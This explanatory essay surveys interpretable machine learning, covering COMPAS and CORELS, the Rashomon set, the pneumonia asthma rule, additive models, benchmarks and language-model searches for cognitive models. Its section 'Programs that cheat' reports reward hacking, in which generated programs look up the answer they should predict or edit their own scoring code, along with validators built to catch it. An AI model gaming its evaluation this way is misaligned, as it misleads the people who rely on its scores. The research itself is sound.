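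Claims about new systems don't always include enough detail to be checked this way. Michigan's prison authorities expect a system due for testing from December 2026 to predict violence about 30% more accurately. Cartwright (2026), in *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior*, notes that their announcement doesn't explain how that figure was calculated.

### Rudin's case against explaining opaque models

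Cynthia Rudin, a member of the CORELS team, concluded from results like these that people should make high-stakes decisions with models they can read, instead of opaque models with explanations added afterwards.

Rudin's argument starts from the limits on faithfulness that Jacovi and Goldberg described. She adds that a perfectly faithful explanation could replace the model. If an explanation is less than perfectly faithful, the person affected can't tell whether it is right about their case. This applies to popular methods such as LIME and SHAP, which the section on credit scoring covers. Rudin gives ProPublica's analysis as an example. The journalists fitted a simple model to the COMPAS scores, found that race made a difference after accounting for age and criminal history, and concluded that COMPAS was biased. But they assumed that age had a straight-line effect on the score. If COMPAS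 treats age differently, they may have attributed to race an effect that came from age.

An opaque score is also hard to combine with other information. The COMPAS score doesn't include the seriousness of the current charge, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. A judge reading the CORELS list can see immediately that it leaves out the seriousness of the charge too.

Data-entry errors are another concern. Rudin calculates that if staff get 1% of answers wrong, more than half of all questionnaires with over 130 questions will contain a mistake. The company's objection about the 137 questions weakens this point, since a score with 26 inputs would contain a mistake about 23% of the time. The rule list needs only three facts, so it would contain one about 3% of the time.

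Rudin proposes that governments could ban opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions wherever a readable model performs equally well. A milder version would require sellers to report how accurate readable alternatives are. Rudin and colleagues say, however, that they do not recommend using the three-rule list.

The Broward comparison is good evidence that courts don't need a secret formula. It is weaker evidence against explaining complex models, because COMPAS probably isn't one. Critics can also object that the data are unusually simple. If age and criminal history contain nearly all the available information, every method will reach the same limit on accuracy. Lin and colleagues found that additional facts improved the ranking of defendants, but the model that used them was a logistic regression, which people can still read. *Machine Learning and Criminal Justice*, a systematic review,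 also found that logistic regression and random forests predict reoffending about equally well. Simple data would therefore explain the tie in Broward County, but this doesn't show that richer criminal records would require an opaque model.

People also prepared the data before any program ran. Someone had reduced each criminal history to a count. The CORELS team had replaced ProPublica's three age groups with five, dividing the under-25s more finely, and two of the three published rules depend on those finer groups. Bloomfield's complaint about choosing characteristics for learning programs applies here too. Rudin accepts the premise and limits the claim to data with meaningful variables, but regards human involvement as an advantage. On a project to predict electrical failures under New York City's streets, different algorithms varied in accuracy by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Performance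 improved more when the team could interpret the results and correct the data.

Images and language are the hardest cases for Rudin's position. A pixel means nothing by itself, so a short list of rules about pixels would be useless. Rudin's group has built image networks that compare parts of a photograph with stored parts of training images, such as the head of a blue jay, and add up the similarities. These networks were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were adapted from. A person can see which parts the network matched, but the network also learns what counts as similar, and that remains hard to understand.

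### The Rashomon set

Rudin uses the Rashomon set, which contains every model whose error is within a chosen tolerance of the best, to explain why simple models often perform as well as complex ones. Breiman took the name in 2001 from a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. The three loan models in the background section belong to one such set, since they make the same two mistakes on the eight loans.

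The set of almost equally accurate models is larger when outcomes are hard to predict. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) starts from the best possible classifier, which predicts the more likely outcome for each person. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 defendants each have a 51% chance of rearrest. Predicting rearrest for one of them is right 51% of the time, and predicting no rearrest is right 49% of the time. There are over a million ways to assign predictions to these 20 people, but the expected accuracy across all 1,000 varies by at most 0.04 percentage points.

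A large set of models with similar accuracy is likely to include a simple one. Suppose the most accurate curve relating age to risk has many small wiggles. Smoothing them out reduces accuracy slightly, and if the loss is within the tolerance, the smooth curve is also in the set. The argument requires simple models that can approximate complex ones, so it makes a readable model likely but doesn't guarantee one or provide a way to find it. It also depends on noise in the outcome, such as the role of chance in whether someone is rearrested. Chance plays no such role in which object a photograph shows, so Rudin expects complex networks to keep their advantage on images and language.

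Recent work suggests that having many equally good models doesn't guarantee that any of them is readable. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) compared sets of 50 neural networks on tasks that included abdominal scans. Statistical tests could distinguish only two of the networks from the best in their set, and a network's performance on one set of held-back images was a poor guide to its performance on another. All of the candidates were neural networks, so choosing a different one wouldn't have given doctors a model they could read. Researchers can now list every accurate small decision tree for some datasets, but *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) notes that they generally can't find the exact Rashomon set, the full set of about equally good models, for neural networks. They have to study the models that their own training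 runs produce.

Many different models can be about equally accurate, which makes it likely that one of them is readable but also limits what anyone can learn from it. When Angelino and colleagues restricted CORELS to age and prior offences, it found a list with two rules. That list predicts an arrest for anyone with more than three prior offences, and for anyone under 25 with two or three. Its accuracy was again comparable to COMPAS's. The three-rule list predicts that a 19-year-old man with no prior offences will be arrested, while the two-rule list predicts that he will not.

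Both lists are readable and about equally accurate, but only one uses sex, so neither is enough to determine whether being male makes an arrest more likely. For this reason, several studies reviewed in *VAR* (2025) measure a variable's importance across the whole Rashomon set instead of in a single model. Even if every model in the set agreed that a variable was important, that would not show that it causes arrests. Rudin points out that past crimes help predict future ones without causing them.

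The choice between the lists could affect whether the 19-year-old goes home. Castillo (2026) summarises a new study in which similarly accurate models gave different estimates of the same inmates' risk of reoffending. The proposed remedy is to use the lower estimate when in doubt. That would favour the 19-year-old, but it only works if someone has built more than one model.

### Biased arrests in a readable rule

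ProPublica's central finding was that black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have received a medium or high score, while white defendants who did reoffend were more likely than black ones to have received a low score. In its *Response to ProPublica*, equivant rejected the charge of bias. Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018) explains the main counterargument, that black and white defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend.

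The CORELS lists produce nearly the same uneven errors, although they don't use race. Angelino and colleagues suggest that age and criminal history explain this. Black defendants in the data tended to be younger and had an average of 4.4 previous crimes, compared with 2.6 for white defendants. The third rule flags everyone with more than three.

A readable rule can still reproduce bias in arrest data. Suppose police patrol one district so heavily that its residents are twice as likely to be arrested for the same behaviour. They will pass the threshold of three prior offences sooner, and the rule will then flag them. The police will also arrest them again more often, so the rule will appear right. Testing it on held-back records won't reveal the problem, because those records come from the same policing. The proof of optimality doesn't help either, because CORELS minimises errors in predicting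 the recorded charges.

Rudin and colleagues agree that convictions would be a better measure than arrests or charges, but they didn't have complete conviction data. *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts using a national database* uses convictions to reduce the effect of biases common in arrest data. This probably helps, but most convictions begin with an arrest, so they can still reflect some of those biases.

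Some prejudices are easier to see in a rule than others. Rudin cites a hand-made scoring system from 1928 that rated a parolee as higher risk for being a "ne'er do well" or a "recent immigrant", and the bias is obvious. The condition "more than three prior offences" is just as easy to read, but to judge whether it is biased, a reader would have to know how the police in Broward County decided whom to arrest.

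## Pneumonia risk: a learned model that doctors could read and correct

Just as arrest records partly reflect what the police did, hospital records partly reflect what the doctors did, because treatment affects who survives. A research team in Pittsburgh encountered this problem in the 1990s, when a program learned a strange rule about asthma.

### Eight models of who would die

In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) wanted to help doctors decide which pneumonia patients they could safely treat at home, where treatment costs less and is usually more comfortable. They used the records of 14,199 adults treated in 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988, about 11% of whom died. Medical experts chose 46 variables, including age, breathing rate and whether the patient had asthma. The team trained eight kinds of model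 on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

One of the eight was a rule learner. Its team included Bruce Buchanan, who had helped build MYCIN, and the program again rated each rule with a certainty factor, this time based on patient records instead of an expert's judgement. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) gives an example of a rule: if systolic blood pressure is below 60, the patient is at high risk. The program generated 738 rules, and a second program selected between 90 and 427 of them for each finished model. When the selected rules disagreed about a patient, the model used the prediction whose rules had the greater total strength.

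Ambrosino and colleagues found that overall accuracy was the wrong goal. When a missed death counted the same as a false alarm, the program classified about 90% of the test patients correctly, but it labelled nearly all of them low risk, and 422 of those patients died. When a missed death counted 30 times as much, the program classified only about 45% correctly but was far more useful. It labelled 1,521 patients low risk, about a third of the total, and 15 of them died, which met the doctors' target of about 1%.

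Another of the eight models was a neural network with eight neurons in its middle layer and about 600 weights. Cooper and colleagues compared the models by counting deaths among the patients each one ranked most likely to survive. Fewer than 1.5% of patients died in the safest 30% identified by each model. The differences were so small that the team estimated it would typically need hundreds of thousands of patients to confirm that another model differed from logistic regression. They also warned that it was difficult to see what the network had learned, or to add medical knowledge that the records lacked.

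### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the rule learner had learned a rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. Rich Caruana had worked on the original comparison, and this later account is the source of the story. The two papers from the 1990s list asthma as a variable but don't mention the rule.

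The pattern in the records was real. Doctors usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. If a hospital had used the rule to decide whom to send home, it would have withheld the treatment that was keeping these patients alive.

Cooper and colleagues had stated the assumption that made this possible, which was that a patient very unlikely to die in hospital would also be very unlikely to die at home. They had to assume this because their records covered only hospital patients. Patients with asthma are a counterexample. A trial that randomly assigned patients to home or hospital would have tested the assumption, but it would have been unethical because some severely ill people would have had to stay at home.

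Caruana and colleagues write that the neural network was the most accurate model. They measure accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The network's AUC was about 0.02 higher than logistic regression's on these patients. On a second pneumonia dataset, the network scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77.

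The team nevertheless decided the network was too risky to use on patients. They assumed it had learned the asthma pattern too, but they knew several ways to correct that, such as retraining it without the asthma patients. They worried about similar patterns that nobody had noticed. If doctors also gave pregnant women especially aggressive treatment, for example, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk, and the team would have had no readable rule in which to see this. They chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but a person could fix this by changing one weight.

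Rudin's argument for readable models is easiest to accept when they are as accurate as opaque ones, as they were in Broward County. The Pittsburgh team gave up some accuracy for a readable model because they feared errors that their test data could not reveal.

### One curve for each variable

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues went back to the same 14,199 patients with a model that they hoped would be both accurate and readable. It is called a generalised additive model with pairwise interactions, and for this problem it has the form

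score = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here β₀ is a baseline that is the same for everyone. Each fⱼ is a curve that assigns risk points to each value of one variable, such as age. Each fᵢⱼ is a grid that assigns extra points to combinations of two variables, such as age and cancer. The score is converted to a probability of death with the same formula as in the loan regression from the background section. That regression is a special case of this model in which every curve is a straight line and there are no grids. A curve can, for example, raise the risk for both very low and very high temperatures, which a straight line can't do.

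The program learns the curves by boosting, which means adding up many small corrections. In simplified form, with invented figures for age, it works like this:

1. Every curve starts flat, so the model gives every patient the average risk of 11%. Its error is 0.89 for a patient who died and −0.11 for a survivor.
2. The program fits a very small decision tree to these errors, using only age. Suppose the tree splits the patients at 67 and finds an average error of +0.04 for the older group and −0.05 for the younger.
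3. The program adds a tenth of each value to the age curve, which rises by 0.004 above 67 and falls by 0.005 below it.
4. It recalculates the errors and does the same for the next variable. After the last variable it returns to age, and it repeats the cycle many times.

Because each tree uses only one variable, all the trees for age add up to a single curve. In an ordinary boosted-tree model, one tree can combine several variables, so nobody can separate the total into one curve per variable. InterpretML's *Explainable Boosting Machine*, the documentation for a free version of the method, explains that the method takes very small steps so that the order of the variables doesn't matter.

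The program adds pairs of variables last. As Caruana (2020) describes in a tutorial, it freezes the single-variable curves, calculates the remaining errors, and ranks the possible pairs by how well they account for those errors. The 46 pneumonia variables form 1,035 pairs, of which the model kept 10, so it had 56 terms in total. Caruana and colleagues trained it on 100 random samples of the patients and used the variation between the results to draw rough error bars around each curve.

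### One patient's score

The following patient and points are invented, except for the baseline and the age score, which are close to the published values.

| Term | Points |
|---|---|
| Baseline | −2.20 |
| Age 82 | +0.20 |
| Asthma | −0.30 |
| 40 breaths per minute | +0.50 |
| High blood urea nitrogen, a possible sign of kidney damage | +0.40 |
| Age and breathing rate in combination | +0.10 |
| All other terms | −0.20 |
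| **Total** | **−1.50** |

A score of −1.50 corresponds to an 18% risk of death. The baseline alone corresponds to 10%, so this patient's predicted risk is above average. A doctor can see from the table that breathing rate contributes the most and that asthma wrongly lowers the predicted risk. The model makes its prediction by adding up these points, so the table shows the actual calculation rather than a separate explanation that might be unfaithful to it.

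### Accuracy in 2015

Caruana and colleagues also tried the method on a much larger problem, predicting which patients would have to return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. These are the AUCs for both:

| Model | Death from pneumonia | Return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| Additive model, curves only | 0.854 | 0.780 |
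| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |

The readable model did best on the pneumonia data, although all five models scored within 0.015 of each other. A later conference abstract, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, reports that the readable model also matched the best neural networks from the 1990s.

Most of the additive model's advantage over logistic regression seems to come from the shape of its curves. For the regression, medical experts had divided continuous variables into ranges, such as ages 69 to 72. When the additive model used the same ranges, its AUC fell by about 0.01.

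### What the curves contained

The asthma pattern was still there. The worry about unnoticed patterns also proved justified, at least for these data. The curves showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk of death, which the 1990s team had missed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, like those with asthma, received earlier or more aggressive care.

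Other curves agreed with medical knowledge. A temperature above 41.5°C added at least one point, and each point multiplies the odds of death by about 2.7. The age curve was flat until 50, rose steeply from 66, and levelled off at a very high risk in old age. It also had small jumps at 67 and 86. The first might reflect retirement, which could have changed people's activity or health insurance. The second might mean that doctors treat patients over 85 differently, but the error bars there are wider and the jump could be due to chance.

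The heart-rate curve was high for very slow and very fast hearts and featureless between 40 and 120 beats per minute. The researchers found no patients in that range because the database recorded normal heart rates as zero. It also recorded missing rates as zero, so 91% of the patients had a recorded heart rate of zero. If a hospital had entered a patient's real heart rate of 80, the heart-rate part of the prediction would have been based on no data.

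The researchers read the curves themselves, with help from two doctors who had worked on the original project. They did not test whether other doctors would notice the same problems, so the study is better evidence that experts can find errors in such a model than that an ordinary hospital would.

### Editing the asthma term

A doctor can correct the model by deleting the asthma term, which raises the invented patient's score to −1.20 and the risk to 23%, or by redrawing the term so that asthma adds risk. If asthma added 0.30 points instead of subtracting them, the risk would be 29%. Deleting a term doesn't shift the average score over the training patients, because the program centres each term to average zero over them.

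Deleting asthma from the model probably doesn't go far enough, because asthma is dangerous and the model would then add no points for it. But the right number of points can't be learned from the records, which don't include patients with asthma who stayed at home. The doctor has to choose the number from experience, as the specialists did with MYCIN's certainty factors. The corrected model is therefore a hybrid in the OECD's sense, with most of its curves learned from data and one written by an expert.

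The other variables complicate the correction further. One of the 46 is the number of diseases a patient has, and Cooper and colleagues include asthma among the ten diseases counted. Someone with asthma therefore gets points from both the disease count and the asthma term, and deleting the asthma term leaves the points from the count in place. Removing asthma from the data and retraining could be worse, because wheezing is also a variable and the program might use it to relearn part of the misleading pattern.

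For the same reason, no curve can be read as the effect of its variable. Caruana and colleagues stress that their model shows correlations, and that its curves, like the weights in the loan regression, depend on which other variables it includes. The curves may also depend on the software's settings. In February 2024, InterpretML's version stopped working through the variables in strict rotation by default, and according to *ExplainableBoostingRegressor*, this change may alter the curves. If a jump at age 67 appeared under one setting but not another, it would be weak evidence that retirement affects risk.

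### A model with 4,456 terms

A doctor could look through the pneumonia model's 56 terms in an afternoon. The model that predicted hospital readmission used 3,956 variables and had 4,456 terms, too many for anyone to keep in mind. So Caruana and colleagues sorted the terms separately for each patient and displayed the six that raised the risk most.

For one patient, all six terms were drugs, most of them for cancer or the side effects of chemotherapy. A doctor could infer that the patient was having aggressive treatment and that the cancer might not be responding. But the six terms add up to only 1.54 points, which would raise the risk from the average of 9% to about 31%. The model predicted 93%, so roughly two thirds of the added points came from terms that weren't on the list.

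There is a full list of terms, and the researchers say that usually fewer than 100 of them matter for any one patient, so a person can check a single prediction thoroughly. Checking the whole model for another rule like the asthma one is much harder, because a dangerous term might be number 3,000 on the list and matter only to a few patients. By Lipton's definitions, a person can still understand each part but can no longer simulate the whole model.

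### Accuracy against newer models

Additive models have fared worse against other models in broader tests than they did on the pneumonia data. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 kinds of model on 51 datasets, each a table with one row per case. It rated the models with Elo, the system used to rank chess players, and set a standard random forest at 1,000. The explainable boosting machine, InterpretML's version of the additive model, reached 1,292 after tuning. Three popular boosted-tree programs, XGBoost (1,446), CatBoost (1,489) and LightGBM (1,532), scored higher. LightGBM's 240-point lead means it should win about 80% of its comparisons with the additive model.

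Elo ratings count wins but ignore their margins, which can be tiny. In a study of screening for heart disease, *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), the explainable boosting machine and XGBoost both scored 0.8430, CatBoost scored 0.8439, and TabICL, a large pretrained model, scored 0.8440. TabICL took 19 minutes on a graphics processor to make predictions for 88,413 people, while the explainable boosting machine took a tenth of a second.

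Pretrained models like TabICL have become the strongest competitors on tables. *TabPFN-3* (2026) describes one, a transformer whose developers trained it entirely on artificial tables. A user gives it a table of past cases with their outcomes, along with the new cases, and it predicts the missing outcomes without any further training. According to its developers, such models displaced boosted trees as the best predictors on small and medium-sized tables within about a year. By November 2026, the TabArena rankings in *TabAbax* (2026) had a pretrained model called Kumo-Tabular at 1,957 and LightGBM at 1,410. (LightGBM's rating differs from the 2025 figure because ratings depend on which other models are in the comparison.)

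The lead is smaller on more varied data. In June, *Beyond IID* (2026) tested 11 models on 142 datasets. It found that tuned traditional methods still beat the open pretrained models on very large tables and on grouped data, where rows belong to groups such as hospitals. By November, newer pretrained models led the overall rankings on these datasets too. On the 98 datasets that involve sorting cases into categories, Kumo-Tabular scored 1,405 and CatBoost scored 1,169.

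On a typical tabular dataset, choosing an additive model now usually means giving up some accuracy, though on medical data the loss may be too small to matter. These benchmarks also can't detect the problem that worried the Pittsburgh team, because test records share the flaws of the training records, as they did in Broward County. A model that had learned that asthma lowers risk would probably score slightly higher than one that a doctor had corrected. A pretrained model might also learn this pattern, but it would have no separate asthma term that a doctor could delete.

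## Animal and human choices: readable programs found by a language model

Caruana and colleagues decided before training that their model would be a sum of curves, so the pneumonia records determined only the shapes of the curves. Choosing the form of a model in advance is harder for psychologists who study how people and animals learn from rewards, because their records show what a subject chose and received but not what it remembered. Their models therefore need internal variables that nobody has observed and rules for updating them. Researchers traditionally invented such models by hand. Several groups now have a language model write candidate models as short computer programs and keep the ones that best predict the choices.

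Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, tried this at Google DeepMind with records from people, rats and fruit flies. In all three experiments, subjects chose repeatedly between options whose payoffs changed over time. People pressed one of four keys and won between 1 and 100 points. Rats poked their noses into one of two ports, and flies entered one of two odours in a Y-shaped maze. Deep Paper, a website that summarises research papers, lists 862 people, 20 rats and 347 flies.

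### The search loop

Castro and colleagues adapted FunSearch, which Google DeepMind had built for mathematics. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts that FunSearch found new solutions to the cap set problem, a puzzle about arranging points. Because it produced programs instead of lists of points, the researchers could study them, notice symmetries, and use those to narrow the search. According to *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery* (2026), the original FunSearch could not fit a program's parameters to data. Models of behaviour need this fitting because one rat may learn faster than another.

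Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*, describe a later version of the loop in detail:

1. The researchers set aside half the subjects, whose records play no part in the search.
2. The language model receives several earlier programs with their scores and edits one of them. Every program takes in the last choice, the last reward and some remembered numbers. It outputs new remembered numbers and a probability for each possible next choice.
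3. A computer fits the program's parameters to each remaining subject by gradient descent, using half of that subject's sessions. It scores the program on the other half, then swaps the halves.
4. Programs with high scores are more likely to appear in later prompts, and the loop returns to step 2. The 2026 searches ran for 100,000 steps.
5. The researchers test the finished programs on the subjects they set aside, fitting the parameters again but leaving the code alone.

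The score is the geometric average of the probabilities that the program gave to the choices the subject made. If those probabilities were 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4, the score would be the cube root of 0.16, or about 0.54. A program that gave each of four keys the same probability would score 0.25.

Unlike CORELS, this search can't prove that it has found the best model. It also depends on human knowledge from the language model's training and the prompt. *Automated Discovery of Interpretable Cognitive Programs underlying Reward-guided behavior* (Castro Rivadeneira, Stachenfeld and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in an early version that modeled rats' choices, prompts that described the data and suggested a standard theory of reward learning led to better programs than uninformative prompts did.

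### Accuracy against hand-made models and neural networks

For each of the three species, Castro and colleagues found programs that predicted choices better than the best hand-made model. Neural networks were harder to match. In the early rat study, a simple network clearly beat both the hand-made models and the discovered programs.

Kasenberg and colleagues closed most of that gap with AlphaEvolve, a successor to FunSearch. They added two datasets, one of monkeys choosing among pictures and one of rats in a two-step task where each choice led by chance to one of two intermediate outcomes. They compared the programs with recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence one step at a time and carry activations forward as a memory. The table gives the best-fitting programs' lead in percentage points of the score.

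| Dataset | Lead over hand-made model | Lead over neural network |
|---|---|---|
| People, four keys | 5.8 | −0.9 |
| Rats, two ports | 0.50 | No significant difference |
| Flies, two odours | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Monkeys, three pictures | 0.47 | 1.0 |
| Rats, two-step task | 1.4 | 0.17 |

The monkey result makes the programs look better than they are, because the network did worse there than even the hand-made model, probably for lack of data. On the human records, the network still had a clear lead.

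### One program's update

The standard equation for learning from reward is

new value = old value + α × (reward − old value)

An option's value is the reward the subject expects from it, and α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The chosen option's value moves part of the way towards the reward received. In the basic equation, the values of the other options do not change.

In the programs that Kasenberg and colleagues found for people, by contrast, the new reward completely replaces the chosen option's old value, as if the person just remembered the last result. The values of the unchosen options drift towards an average of recent rewards, whichever option earned them.

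Suppose α is 0.3 and a person wins 80 points by pressing key A. The recent average reward rises from 50 to 56, a fifth of the way towards 80. The values of the keys not pressed then move a quarter of the way towards 56.

| Key | Value before | Standard equation | Discovered rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (chosen) | 50 | 59 | 80 |
| B | 40 | 40 | 44 |
| C | 60 | 60 | 59 |
| D | 36 | 36 | 41 |

These models usually make the probability of a choice proportional to e^(β × value), where β measures how closely choices follow values. When β is 0.1, the standard equation gives a 42% chance that the person presses A again, and the discovered rule gives 85%.

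The two rules differ further after a second press. Suppose the person presses A again and wins 60. Under the standard equation, the earlier win still raises A's value, which is now 59.3 but would be only 53 if the first press had won 50 instead of 80. Under the discovered rule, A is worth 60 either way. The earlier 80 now affects only the recent average, through which it has raised the value of each of the other keys by about 2.3 points. Under this rule, a big win two presses ago should therefore make the person slightly more likely to switch.

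Kasenberg and colleagues checked this strange prediction against the records. The most recent reward did encourage people to repeat a choice, while rewards from two to ten presses earlier encouraged them to switch. The hand-made model did not reproduce this pattern.

Two of the programs also contained a rule about habit. Standard models assume that the more times in a row someone has pressed one key, the more likely they are to return to it after trying another. In these programs, a single press of another key could erase the habit. The data partly supported this rule, since the chance of returning rose with the length of the run up to about five presses, then began to fall. Both checks reanalysed existing data, so they are weaker evidence than a new experiment would be, but nobody had thought to look for either pattern before reading the code.

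### Reading the code

The researchers had to experiment on the human programs to understand them, even though they were experts reading short code in their own field's vocabulary. At first they mistook the rule for the chosen key for a version of the standard equation, with a gradual update. The mistake is easy to make because the standard equation becomes complete replacement when α is 1. They corrected it with automatic ablations, interventions in which a computer deletes a line, sets a result to zero or one, or cuts an operation such as x + y down to x, and then scores the altered program again. These tests showed that simple replacement was enough.

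Most of the code was not short to begin with. The best-fitting programs were long and repetitive, and one had 20 remembered variables. Kasenberg and colleagues measured complexity by Halstead effort, a formula from software engineering that estimates how much work a programmer would need to understand a program. It counts operators, such as + and =, and operands, such as variables:

volume = total symbols × log₂(distinct symbols)

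difficulty = (distinct operators ÷ 2) × (total operands ÷ distinct operands)

effort = volume × difficulty

Not counting brackets, the standard equation has four operators and five operands, three of them distinct. Its volume is 9 × log₂7 (about 25), its difficulty is 3.3, and its effort is about 84. The replacement rule, "value = reward", has an effort of 2.4.

A second search then looked for simpler programs that kept a set share of the best program's lead over the hand-made model.

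| Share of the lead kept | Effort, compared with best-fitting program | How well the researchers understood the code |
|---|---|---|
| At least 50% | 10% | Readily |
| At least 75% | 14% | Fully, with moderate effort |
| At least 90% | 30% | Often not fully |

The simplest group averaged 59% of the hand-made models' effort, and nearly all the programs still predicted better than those models. But the last column is the team's own judgement. The team didn't test whether outside psychologists could read the code and predict its behaviour, which would be better evidence of understanding.

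Halstead effort also ignores names and comments. Replacing "learning rate" with "x7" throughout a program would make it much harder to read without changing its score. Kasenberg and colleagues therefore had another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rewrite the simplified programs for readability. They checked each rewrite by running both versions on the same 100 random sequences and comparing the outputs, and 41 of 43 programs passed. This is a good test of the code, but a rewrite with false comments could still pass, because comments don't affect a program's output.

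Even an accurate description in words may not specify the mechanism. *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026) points out that psychological theories in prose often don't determine a single program. For example, "unchosen values fade" could mean that they fade to zero or to the recent average, and the two readings make different predictions.

### Programs that cheat

A search that rewards accurate prediction will also reward programs that cheat. *AI Finds A Way* mentions that FunSearch sometimes tried to exploit its scoring. In a model of behaviour, the simplest cheat is for the program to look up the choice it is supposed to predict.

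In *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026) built a validator to catch this. Their system, DisCo, alters the data from later trials and rejects a program if its predictions for earlier trials change. It also rejects programs that use the current choice or give different outputs for identical inputs. A separate component checks for parameters that overlap or barely vary between people and prompts the language model to simplify the program to remove them.

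On a planning task, DisCo's programs averaged about 221 on a measure that combines accuracy with a penalty for extra parameters, where lower is better. The best hand-made model scored 255. When Kwon and colleagues switched off both components and started from the simpler of two hand-made models, the average fell to 158, though scores varied widely between runs. The lower average is not clear evidence of improvement, because 17.8% of the accepted programs gave inconsistent outputs and 2.5% used the choice they were meant to predict.

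The researchers also tested GeCCo, an earlier system, on three tasks. For each task, only three of its five final programs were valid, compared with all five of DisCo's. Some of the invalid programs used people's recorded responses. Others miscalculated their own scores because GeCCo lets the language model edit the scoring code. For instance, some used probabilities that didn't add up to one. A person could have found these errors by reading the programs closely, but not from the scores alone.

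Kwon and colleagues also asked whether the parameters meant anything outside the task. One parameter represents how much a person plans ahead. In three representative runs with the validator, it was higher in people with higher IQ scores and lower in older people, as earlier research had found. The correlations were weak, between 0.12 and 0.23 in size, so they give modest support for calling the parameter "planning".

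### Different programs for the same behaviour

Different models can fit the same data almost equally well, which is the Rashomon problem seen in Broward County. This matters more here because the aim is to learn how a mind works. On DisCo's learning task, the hand-made model explains differences between people by how strongly they react to good and bad surprises. The discovered model uses one learning rate and explains the differences by how fast people forget options they haven't chosen. It fits better, but both accounts are plausible, and a third might fit equally well. The discovered model can at least be tested, because it implies that the longer people have ignored an option, the slower they will be to return to it once it has become the best one.

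Agreement between separate searches is weaker evidence when the same language model proposed all the programs. Eight of Kasenberg and colleagues' nine programs for monkeys tracked the novelty of a picture separately from its expected reward, where earlier models had combined them, but one language model had proposed all nine. Jagadish, Rmus and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an automated science of the mind*, warn that such searches inherit biases from the language model's training data, and that different programs can produce indistinguishable behaviour. They suggest requiring a program to predict brain recordings as well as choices. If monkeys do track novelty separately, some of their brain activity should vary with novelty.

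*Automated Discovery of Sparse and Interpretable Cognitive Equations* presents SPICE, a method that does not use a language model. It fits recurrent networks to people's behaviour and then extracts short equations from the networks. Jagadish and colleagues consider equation searches of this kind more dependent on the data but more limited in the models they can express.

The ambiguity is greatest when researchers try to explain a single answer. In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied wrong answers to ARC puzzles. In these puzzles, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The researchers gave a language model the correct program and a person's wrong answer, and the model proposed small edits to the program. They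 kept an edited program only if it reproduced the wrong answer exactly.

This worked for 49% of the errors they analysed. In one case, the correct rule was to select the least common object, but a program that selected the rightmost object gave the person's answer. The rightmost-object rule fits the first two examples in the puzzle but not the third, so it is a believable mistake. For half of the explained errors, however, at least two different programs reproduced the person's answer. LeGris and colleagues also note that the programs don't describe how a person arrived at a rule.

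People can read each of these programs and run it to see exactly how it reaches its predictions. But when a program is used to explain a person's choices, it is an after-the-fact explanation of something opaque, and it may be unfaithful in the same way as the lender's letter. Kasenberg and colleagues therefore treat their programs as candidate hypotheses.

The same holds when the subject is a machine. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) searched for programs that predict how people and language models play repeated rock-paper-scissors. They used records of 411 people and four language models playing against the same 15 simple bots. The strongest language models won more often than people did. For both people and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the simplest of the best programs learned the value of each move and tracked the opponent's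 habits. Gemini's program used a more detailed record of the opponent and also took account of what other moves would have earned. Wang and colleagues fitted these programs to moves alone, so researchers would have to look inside the network to find out whether Gemini contains anything like that record.

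## Credit scoring: explaining an opaque decision to the person refused

People refused credit can usually see the decision but not how it was made. The psychologists in the last section had the same problem with their subjects' choices, but in credit scoring a company has the formula. European Union (EU) law gives the person refused a right to an explanation, and a dispute over a phone contract worth €10 a month has clarified what that explanation must contain.

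### The refused phone contract

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, concerns a customer identified as CK. A mobile operator in Austria refused her a contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to give CK meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The agency challenged the order in court, arguing that because of its trade secrets it did not have to tell her more than it already had. It lost in 2019 but still gave her no further information.

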